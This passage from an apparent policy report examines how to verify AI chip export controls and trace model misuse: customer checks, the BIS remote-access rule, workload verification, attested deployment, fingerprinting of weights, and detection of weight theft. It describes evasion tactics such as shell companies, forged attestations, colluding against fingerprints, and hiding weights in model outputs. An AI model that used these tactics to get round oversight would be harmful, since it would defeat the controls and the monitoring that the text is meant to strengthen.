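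*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a check that would disclose even less about location. The chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures its own position, and proves only that it is in an allowed area. This would protect the owner's privacy better, but investigators would learn less and would have to trust the chip's own measurement.

The clause on kill switches is less reassuring than supporters suggest. Under it, the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require them, but the department is not forbidden to do so. The bill's wording at one point also listed "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips as a subject for official study, and some supporters of location checks openly want chips that stop working in the wrong place. Nvidia's worry about what might follow is therefore reasonable, though its objection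 is to a later step rather than to measuring a delay.

False alarms are a practical problem regardless of the law. Suppose landmarks check 100,000 chips a day and wrongly flag 1% of them. BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a day, more than half as many as the end-use checks it made in all of fiscal 2025. If errors were independent, alerting BIS only when a chip is flagged three days in a row would cut the number to about one every ten days. But a data centre with badly routed traffic will cause slow replies from all its chips every day. In such cases, BIS could group alarms by site and ask the operator to fix its connection or let a landmark operate nearby.

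Industry groups told Congress in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were burdensome and needed a full feasibility review. An industry group that included Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence weakens that claim, because Nvidia itself now offers location checks for BIS audits. But it does not show whether the checks would withstand a determined smuggler, or whether every exporter could adopt them within a year. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that Nvidia needs only to update the firmware, because the key is already on the chip. If he is right, the checks would not require a major chip redesign, which usually takes two to three years.

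The objection about sales is harder to assess. Foreign buyers might prefer Huawei's chips to American ones that Washington can locate. Supporters answer that verified chips could make Washington more willing to approve sales to countries where it fears diversion, so exporters might gain customers as well as lose them. Beijing questioned the H20 before any tracking requirement existed, which suggests that a proposal alone can damage trust, but China may also have objected because it wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

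Nvidia's new rule might provide better evidence, because foreign neoclouds have to accept location checks and American ones do not. If the foreign companies began buying from other suppliers, the fear of lost sales would look justified. But researchers would struggle to isolate the effect, because the November licence rule had changed the terms for many of the same companies less than two weeks earlier.

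## Checking who uses the chips and for what

Timing signals could confirm that all 1,000 chips in the hypothetical shipment are still near Kuala Lumpur even while Company X uses them all over the internet from Shenzhen. Detecting this requires checking either the data centre's customers or the work its chips are doing. Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have made chip sellers and data centres responsible for checking the customers. Researchers have proposed ways to check the work, but hardly anyone has tried them in a large commercial data centre.

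### Customer checks and shell companies

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they are meant to stop criminals opening accounts under other people's names. A data centre usually checks ownership first. It asks a new customer for its registration papers and shareholders, then traces the owners of each corporate shareholder until it reaches people or a listed company. If a Singaporean customer belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a firm in Shenzhen, the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese.

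The islands do not publish shareholders' names, so the operator depends on documents the customer supplies. USCBC (2025), a trade association of American companies that do business in China, complained that ownership information is often "incomplete or unobtainable". It was objecting to BIS's suspended rule on subsidiaries of listed parties, but the operator faces the same difficulty. A customer can also hide its real owner by putting its shares in the name of a trusted individual, which leaves no corporate link to find.

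Operators can compare an order with the customer's business. BIS tells exporters to watch for buyers who are reluctant to discuss the end use, and for products whose capabilities do not fit the buyer's line of business. A four-person consultancy that rents 2,000 chips is an obvious mismatch. This comparison catches careless shell companies, but a careful one will have a website, engineers and some real customers. It is harder, though not impossible, for a shell company to disguise where its payments come from and where its engineers log in from.

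Auditors can also compare the customer list with what the chips did. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and its books list 600 as rented to Chinese companies, 8,400 as rented to others and 1,000 as idle. An idle H100 draws very roughly a tenth of its 700-watt maximum, so the idle chips should need about 70 kilowatts. If the meters on their racks read 600 kilowatts, somebody is using them. Such comparisons may become easier in Malaysia, whose trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

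An audit of this kind relies on each customer's declared identity, so it would find no discrepancy if a Shenzhen firm rented through ten Singaporean shell companies with 300 chips each. Network traffic is a better clue, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. Heavy traffic between the accounts of ten supposedly unrelated customers would be strong evidence that one party was behind them all.

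### The 12 million TPP threshold

The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives or will give companies based in China and the other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. According to export lawyers writing in National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks.

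The threshold applies to the computing power that the covered companies can use, not to the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, but renting 400 each to two Chinese companies would cross it, because the total is 12.7 million TPP.

Linked sites count as one towards the licence threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers in each of its halls in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Each hall supplies about 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the halls run separately. If the operator's software moves jobs between them, the total is 14.2 million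 and the operator's suppliers need a licence. An auditor would have to look for a shared job scheduler or shared storage, which an operator can reconfigure after the visit.

A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. The rule doesn't clearly cover this, because it counts chips by data centre, not by customer. No operator would see the other four contracts. If the company joined the sites to train one model, BIS might argue that it had linked them.

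Even under a single contract below the threshold, a tenant could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, though more slowly. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A tenant with 750 of these chips could do that much work in about five months.

The data centre's location also matters. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the new control does not by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents them there, according to the National Law Review article. WilmerHale notes that the control does not exempt American operators abroad.

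### What sellers must find out

A chip seller has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre does not provide this information, the presumption of knowledge applies unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls these requirements "layered", because the seller has to check how the data centre checks its own customers.

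In practice, a data centre that does not answer cannot get more chips unless BIS licenses the sale. This penalty is strong for a data centre that is still expanding but weak for one that already has all the chips it needs. A dishonest operator also gains more from a false answer than from silence, because a plausible customer list raises no red flag for the seller to resolve.

The seller must also know about some of its customers' customers. Holland & Knight report that a licence may be necessary when a non-Chinese company rents the chips and trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives a similar reading. If a European start-up rented 800 chips and sold its model to a Shanghai retailer, the company that rented out the chips might therefore fall under the rule, even if nobody in China used them.

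A seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. Data centres already supplying Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A&O Shearman note that the rule does not define "significant volume", though 12 million TPP is the natural reading. BIS's January terms for chip sales to China also require customer screening to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026).

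BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users, because it sees less danger in them. The supplier has to file a report, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose. It must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. An online retailer could use thousands of chips without a licence, provided that it never also used them to train a chatbot.

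A signed declaration is weak evidence of exclusive use over several years. The categories of use are also becoming more alike. In 2025, the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, a recommender that generates a list of videos much as a language model generates words. Because its output is a list of existing videos, it may well qualify, but its chips would be doing work very similar to a language model's.

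### Whether BIS changed the past

BIS also announced an interpretation of its 2023 chip rule that could make past rentals unlawful. The rule covers chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. BIS now says this phrase always covered chips that such a company bought indirectly, and chips in any data centre where it was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than 50% of the computing power. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that such companies receive or use themselves. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

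The complaint is that BIS had told the industry something different. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that the agency thought it lacked the authority. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre projects "significant but contestable".

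BIS can reasonably answer that the 2009 opinion concerned the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 control concerns the shipment of chips. If an operator bought 5,000 chips because a Chinese tenant had already agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say the operator bought them for that tenant. The argument is much weaker if the operator bought chips for the general market and later found that most of the demand came from China, because the chips were not meant for any particular customer when they shipped.

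Megaspeed appeared to serve customers in China remotely. If those customers used more than half of a site's computing power, BIS could now treat the original chip shipments as violations, even if no chip ever left the site. Proving that they used that much would require records of each tenant's use since 2023, which operators had little reason to keep.

The 50% test and the new threshold can also give different results for the same site. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that rented 49% of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies would pass the 50% test but supply more than six times the new threshold.

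### Telling training from other work

Customer checks rely mostly on documents, and a renter can lie about its purpose as easily as about who owns it. Technical checks examine the computing itself. The ones below differ in how much they disclose and how much testing they have had.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Power, network and utilisation readings | A likely label, such as training | Jobs from cooperative users |
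| Log re-execution | Signed log, code, data and saved weights | Match or mismatch on a sample | Exact re-runs of small models |
| Limits on linking | A list of chips that may connect | Large clusters that run slowly or not at all | Chips sold with slower links |
| Hardware-enabled guarantee | An agreed rule and the chip's activity | Signed proof, or a refusal to run | Separate parts, no complete system |

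Workload classification relies on the regular pattern of large training runs. Thousands of chips calculate, exchange their results, and start again together, with occasional pauses to save the model. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s and reported that chips starting and stopping together could change the site's power use by tens of megawatts. A service that answers users' questions has a load that rises and falls with the time of day, and only the small groups of chips that share a copy of the model exchange much data.

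An operator can collect these readings without opening a customer's files. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provides a labelled set of jobs from a university computing cluster so that others can train software to recognise which kind of neural network each job was running. Such results show that the readings contain useful information, but the cluster's users were not trying to disguise their jobs.

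Operators may disguise training without meaning to. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes ways to protect the electricity grid by smoothing out swings in power use, including by running extra calculations during pauses in training. This smoothing removes one of the clearest signs of training. Training also increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. While it generates them, the chips behave much as they would when serving users.

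Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms if prohibited jobs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are prohibited, and the classifier flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 95 prohibited jobs and 495 permitted ones, so only about one flag in six is right. Flags this unreliable are good enough for choosing which customers to question, but not for revoking a licence.

Nvidia has tried acting on such labels automatically in a much cheaper product. In 2021 it sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at half speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and in 2022 outside programmers restored full mining speed on most of the others. Like a smuggler, the cards' owners had physical access to the hardware and a financial reason to defeat the limit.

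### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector who needs more than a likely label for a workload can ask for a log and check whether it is true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one design. At intervals, each chip records a hash of the model weights it holds (a short value that changes if the weights change). The developer keeps the training code, the training data and the saved weights. The inspector later picks part of the training run, repeats its calculations from the starting weights and checks whether they produce the ending weights.

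The formula for sampling chips also applies here. A training run that lasts 60 days and saves its weights every hour has 1,440 one-hour segments. If the developer faked a tenth of them, re-running 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance of catching at least one fake and uses about 2% of the original run's compute.

A match shows that the logged work took place, but a customer could truthfully log an innocent job and run another in the remaining time. Inspectors therefore also have to compare durations. If the same chips can repeat an hour of logged work in 40 minutes, 20 minutes are unaccounted for. Ordinary inefficiency will explain some of the gap, and a dishonest customer can hide other work within whatever allowance inspectors make for it.

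Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because chips add numbers in slightly different orders, and the rounding differences grow over thousands of steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, describes a method that calculates with extra precision and records how the trainer rounded borderline results, so that the auditor can round the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. DeepSeek's V3 has several thousand times as many parameters as that version of GPT-2.

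Accepting approximate matches instead leaves room for forgery. Proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, allowed small differences between the log and the re-run, and other researchers soon constructed false logs that fell within the tolerance. Log re-execution is well understood in principle and has worked on small models, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a training run across thousands of chips whose owner was trying to cheat.

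### Limiting how chips connect

Manufacturers could design chips to make large training runs difficult. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a "fixed set" method, in which each chip exchanges data at full speed only with listed chips, such as the others in its rack. A buyer could still serve users or fine-tune models on the rack, but could not combine hundreds of racks to train a leading model.

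The United States has tested a cruder version. Its 2022 controls restricted chips partly by link speed, so Nvidia cut the H800's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s, programming part of each chip to manage communication more efficiently. By then BIS had dropped link speed from its criteria. The H800 had slower connections but no limit on the number of chips connected, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that a fixed set would fail too.

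Training methods that need less communication are a more serious problem for the fixed set. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips spread over three continents, and reported that it had cut the data they exchanged about 400-fold. The model was small by the standards of leading developers, but if the method works at larger scale, chips could train together over links far slower than those in a data centre. The restriction would also do little about uses that need few chips, including password cracking and most of the military work described in Chinese tenders. The restriction is still only a proposal for data-centre chips.

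### A processor that certifies compliance

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the 2025 proposal that included a private location check, describes a more general device. A guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to resist or reveal tampering, and monitors what the chip does. The parties agree on a rule and write it as software. The processor either signs a statement that the chip complied or blocks any job that would break the rule. It could, for example, count the calculations each customer performs and certify that no customer exceeded an agreed total, without revealing the model or the data.

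Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that encrypts a customer's data and attests to the chip's configuration, so the customer doesn't have to trust the data centre. A verification system could use the same functions to provide evidence to outsiders. But *TEE.fail*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from the Intel and AMD processors that such systems rely on. The researchers could then forge attestations, including ones that falsely showed an Nvidia chip in confidential mode.

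The attack requires physical access to the server. A cloud customer may reasonably assume that its provider won't try it, but in an export dispute the operator of the server is often the suspect. The proposal therefore depends on the enclosure, which is also its least proven part. Nobody has publicly shown a complete guarantee processor working on a large cluster. Even a perfect one would certify the work done under a customer's account but wouldn't show who owns the customer.

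### Confidentiality and proof

Each of these checks requires someone to disclose valuable information. Under the November rule, a data centre may have to give customer details to a chip seller, and Nvidia has invested in several companies that compete to rent out chips. An independent auditor could instead examine the customer list and report only the total TPP that goes to covered companies. The rule requires "sufficient information", and it is unclear whether BIS would accept a summary.

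Re-running a log is more intrusive, since whoever repeats the calculations needs the customer's weights, code and training data, which may be its most valuable property. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to give these to an American inspector, and most American companies would refuse a foreign inspector too. Power readings give an inspector much less information about the customer's work, but a suspicious reading may have an innocent explanation. Customers generally have the most reason to withhold the evidence that would settle a dispute.

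Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem in nuclear inspection. They developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without disclosing the design of the warhead part inside. An information barrier kept the measurements inside the machine and displayed only a pass or a fail. The countries never put the equipment into routine use. Each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with the machine, because the host feared a leak and the inspectors feared a false pass.

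A similar arrangement for AI would re-run the sampled work on a small cluster that both parties had examined and that had no outside connection, and release only whether the results matched. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, need no trusted machine. They let one party prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, when the run itself takes seconds at most. Proving months of training this way would take far more computation than the training, so for now a shared cluster is the more realistic choice.

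## Supplying a model without losing track of it

The confidential mode that could help a data centre prove what its chips did also lets a company put a model in a customer's building without handing over readable weights. This arrangement falls between hosting, where the supplier can see every request, and open release, where it sees none. The table orders five arrangements by how much the supplier can still see and stop.

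| Arrangement | Evidence of misuse | Who holds it | Can the supplier end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted on the supplier's servers | Prompts, answers, accounts, payments | Supplier, until it deletes them | Yes, within hours |
| Supplier's machines in the customer's country | The same | Supplier, within reach of the host government | Yes, unless the host government seizes the machines |
| Encrypted weights on attested hardware at the customer's site | Signed usage records, perhaps prompts | Customer, with records going to the supplier or an auditor | Yes, when the current key expires |
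| Weights given to named parties under licence | Contract, delivery record, perhaps a fingerprint | Supplier has the contract, customer has any record of use | Only by persuading the customer or a court |
| Open release | Whatever the user leaves behind | User, victim or police | No |

A supplier that hosts its own models can cut off access quickly. The Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was cutting off all users, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers at short notice.

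A supplier that hosts a model may delete its records before anyone needs them. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. If a victim comes forward after two months, the prompts may be gone unless the company had already noticed the account and saved its records.

Some customers want the servers in their own country, often because of data-protection law. The supplier still runs the software and collects the same records, but the host government can order local staff to hand over those records, or it can seize the servers and the model weights on them.

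### Running a closed model on the customer's machines

In attested deployment, the customer has the servers and the supplier keeps the key to the weights. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its closed Gemini models in customers' own data centres, on Nvidia Blackwell machines in confidential mode. A full version, with records for an outside auditor, would work like this:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file. The customer can copy the file but cannot use it without the key.
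2. The customer's server starts in confidential mode. Its processors compute a hash of the software they have loaded and sign it, together with a new random number from the supplier's key server. The signatures prove which chips and which software are running.
3. The key server checks the signatures against the manufacturers' records and the hash against a list of approved software. It can also refuse any chip that the supplier has not registered to this customer.
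4. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected memory of that particular server can open.
5. The approved software decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the customer's administrators cannot read them, and answers requests.
6. At set intervals the software signs a numbered usage record and sends it to the supplier or the auditor.
7. The key expires, and the server has to repeat the process to get another.

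The supplier can end access by letting the key expire. Suppose the key lasts 24 hours and the software sends a record every hour. A customer who cuts the connection can run the model unobserved for at most 24 hours, and the supplier will notice the missing records after one hour. A military site with no outside connection would need a much longer key. With a 90-day key, the supplier might learn of misuse three months late. The customer also controls the server's clock and could set it back, so the software should take the time from the key server or stop after a fixed amount of work.

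Customers who choose this arrangement usually want to keep their prompts private, so the usage records would probably contain totals and automated warnings but not the text of requests. A warning that 300 requests concerned malware would justify asking for the prompts, but the customer might already have deleted them. The contract could therefore require the customer to keep encrypted prompts for a year, while the software sends the auditor a hash of each one so that any later change can be detected.

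The main weakness is physical access, which the TEE.fail attack requires, because the customer has the server to itself for years. Extracting the weights once would give the customer the whole model permanently, which is worse than a smuggler extracting one chip's key and faking that chip's location. A flaw in the approved software could also expose the weights, and anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could vouch for a fake machine. Attested deployment doesn't prevent distillation either, since the customer can still collect the model's answers.

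Confidential mode seems to slow models only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's Hopper chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and hardly slowed larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the GPU. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters. The leading models run across many chips, which exchange data that also needs protection, so confidential mode could slow those models more.

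### A different fingerprint for each recipient

A supplier that hands readable weights to several customers can plant a different secret prompt and response in each copy. If a copy turns up online, the supplier tries each customer's prompt until one produces its planted response. This identifies the customer whose copy leaked but not the leaker, who might be an employee, a hacker who broke into the customer's network, or somebody at the supplier, which also had that copy. The supplier could avoid suspicion by having an independent party plant the responses and deliver the copies.

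At least one such leak has happened. Miqu, the Mistral model descended from Llama 2, appeared online in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy. He did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify the customer.

Recipients who cooperate can defeat a simple fingerprinting scheme. Two customers can average their models' weights, which weakens both fingerprints. They can also run both copies and discard any answer on which the two disagree. Each secret response exists in only one copy, so the supplier won't see it when testing the combined system. This doubles the computation for every answer, though an organisation with a strong reason to hide its source might accept that.

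The supplier can counter this by giving customers overlapping sets of fingerprints. Suppose it creates 10,000 and plants a random half in each copy. Two colluders who discard every disagreement between their copies still leave the roughly 2,500 fingerprints that both copies contain. An innocent customer's copy contains only about half of these, so the supplier can identify both colluders. The evidence weakens quickly as the group grows. Ten colluders share only about ten fingerprints, and an innocent customer's copy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing all of them. With 100 customers, the chance that at least one innocent customer matches as well as the colluders is nearly one in ten.

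Planting that many fingerprints appears feasible. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 into a model with 2 billion parameters without noticeably harming its abilities. But the calculation above assumes that colluders don't fine-tune the combined model. They can, and doing so may erase some of the fingerprints they share.

### Catching weights on their way out

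Stealing a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the best evidence may be a record of unusual traffic. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief with an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about nine minutes, but anyone monitoring the connection would see the surge. A thief who took 10 gigabytes a day would need 67 days but might go unnoticed.

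Text answers are tiny compared with a model's weights, so a developer can cap the data that leaves the servers holding the weights without affecting customers much. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

A thief who controls the servers could still hide pieces of the weights in the answers themselves, for example by using the choice between two equally suitable words to encode a 0 or a 1. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed having a separate trusted server repeat a sample of the requests with the same random numbers and flag words that the model would have been very unlikely to choose. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this check cut the information a thief could hide to under 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

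A busy service might produce 500,000 tokens a second. Each token can carry at most about two bytes of hidden data, so a thief who could choose every token freely would need about eight days to get V3 out. At 0.5% of that rate, it would take more than four years. The check requires a server that the thief doesn't control, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. At a customer's site, the customer usually runs the network, so the supplier has to rely on the encryption.

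### The American control on closed weights

The US government briefly tried to license transfers of model weights. In January 2025, BIS issued the first export controls on weights (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*). They covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 29,000 H100s could do in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). BIS would by default deny licences to companies based outside the United States and 18 allies. Companies based in the United States or those allies could use a licence exception if they stored the weights in a facility that met BIS's security requirements.

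BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on American-controlled chips. It warned cloud providers to be careful when a foreign company's American subsidiary rented chips to train a model above the threshold, because the parent might move the weights to its home country. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with other countries. Some AI companies had supported the rule, while others had attacked it. BIS formally deleted the control in its November 2026 rule.

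Supporters of export licences for model weights can point out that nobody can recall a copied file, so a government has to act before the transfer. A licence would also record who was to receive the weights and where they would be kept. Without a licence requirement, a company that gives its weights to an unsuitable foreign partner may not be breaking any export rule.

The argument against the control is that it would have affected few transfers. Developers of closed models already guard their weights for commercial reasons, and a licence requirement doesn't stop theft. The threshold would have missed capable models such as V3, whose final training run took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the same arithmetic, a twenty-fifth of the limit. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt, so each strong open release, including those from China, would have exempted more of them. Foreign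 users can also get much of a model's value from its answers. Just Security argues that sensitive technical information in a model's outputs remains a problem whatever governments do about the weights.

The second case seems stronger, except that the security requirements for storing weights abroad would have made theft harder, and nothing in the November rule does the same. BIS now relies mainly on controlling the chips that companies use to train and run models.

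The government has regulated hosted models through letters to individual companies. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mayer Brown analysis published on Mondaq, the department's June letter to Anthropic was the first to treat a model itself as a controlled item and access to a hosted model as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government gained a promise of evidence from the company's logs, but there is no published standard for what Anthropic must report.

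### What open release offers in return

Users who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it through a shutdown like the one in June. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the eighteen-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models and revealed that Washington effectively had a kill switch. Lawfare reports that the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". A supplier's ability to cut off a criminal also lets its government cut off a foreign hospital, so customers abroad have good reason to care about it.

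Open weights also let outside researchers study exactly the model that people use and repeat an experiment years later, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change or retire it. Several tracing methods depend on published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, for example, needed the original Llama weights, which Meta had released, to show that some services ran altered versions of the model.

Open release also helps competition and access. A Tech Policy Press article says it lets entrepreneurs adapt models to specialised uses and run them on their own or rented machines, but argues that open models should still undergo American risk reviews. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and proprietary models helps defensive AI tools spread widely. A small hospital or water company may be unable to afford a hosted service or to send it confidential data.

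It is hard to keep these benefits while adding the controls of a hosted service. Just Security points out that export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers, so the models would no longer be open. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate for the largest models, though not for those small enough to run on a laptop. V3's 671 gigabytes would just about fill five H200s, and most people who wanted to run it would have to rent them from a company that keeps customer records.

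Whether these benefits justify losing traceability depends on how much risk the new model adds to that of models already available. If it adds little, keeping it closed would also yield little evidence of misuse, because a criminal would use another model. If it is the first model that can help an amateur with a dangerous task, publishing it is much harder to justify. Developers can investigate this before release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one for harmful biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level.

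A developer could also host a model for six months, study how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. That would reveal common kinds of misuse while the developer could still respond. It would reveal less about the most careful criminals, who could wait for the weights.

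## Agreeing the evidence and the consequences before a transfer

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of them. A company that sells chips, or gives weights to a named customer, can set terms before delivery, because the buyer will usually agree to conditions to get the goods. Once the goods arrive, the supplier has little to withhold except future deliveries, so it should get the buyer to agree in advance to provide any evidence it will need later.

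### Terms that make a breach provable

Every later comparison depends on a baseline that lists the chips' serial numbers, the sites where they will run, the companies that will use them and the work they will do. In the invented shipment, the freight forwarder's invoice was strong evidence only because investigators could match its 940 serial numbers with a list of all 1,000. A similar comparison may soon matter in the real case of servers reportedly found in Shanghai. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. That narrows the search to whoever handled the servers after the sale.

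The baseline also has to be updated to reflect lawful changes. Much of the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors is about whether they were in storage or at another site. If Megaspeed had been required to report each move within, say, ten days, it would either have reports on file showing where the processors went or be in breach for not filing them.

The parties should also agree who keeps the records, because a buyer who holds the only copy could get rid of it to hide misuse. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies upload licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts to a platform run by BIS, where software could compare them. An auditor would then trace a random sample of chips through these records from manufacturer to data centre, as certifiers already do for sustainably sourced commodities. Avellar and Grunewald concede that this check would fail against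 a sophisticated smuggler with forged papers.

How often checks take place determines how long a diversion can stay hidden. If an inspector visits once a year on a predictable date, a buyer who ships the chips out the day after a visit has almost twelve months before the next one. Automatic location checks can run daily but produce more false alarms, and visits are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run the location checks all the time and save visits for the sites they flag.

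Diversion is hard to prove, so the agreement should also treat acts that are easy to prove as breaches, such as refusing an inspector, missing a report or moving a chip without notice. Nuclear safeguards work this way. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in April the board reported the country without having to show that it had built a weapon.

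The buyer is usually the party that can explain a discrepancy. The agreement can set a deadline for the explanation and specify what evidence will count, such as the failed chip itself or a transport document from an independent carrier. This is fair only if the buyer knew beforehand which records to keep, because otherwise the rule penalises companies with poor records along with dishonest ones.

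The agreement also has to say what follows a breach, from written questions to an inspection to suspended supply. A suspension works only if it binds everyone who could supply the buyer. Nvidia says it stopped its own sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. But its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a House committee that he may not have informed Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia of a later decision to block sales, and some of them may have kept selling to Megaspeed, according to the committee's summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million.

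Delivering in stages preserves some leverage over the buyer. A buyer who receives 75,000 chips at once can divert them all and lose only the chance of another order. If the same order arrives in five lots of 15,000, each released after a satisfactory check on the previous one, a buyer who diverts the first lot risks losing the remaining 60,000 chips.

### Why one alarm is not proof

Suppose that 2% of sites divert chips, and that an automatic check flags 90% of those sites but also 5% of the honest ones. If d is the share of sites that divert, h the share of those that the check catches and w the share of honest sites it wrongly flags, the share of flagged sites that are really diverting is:

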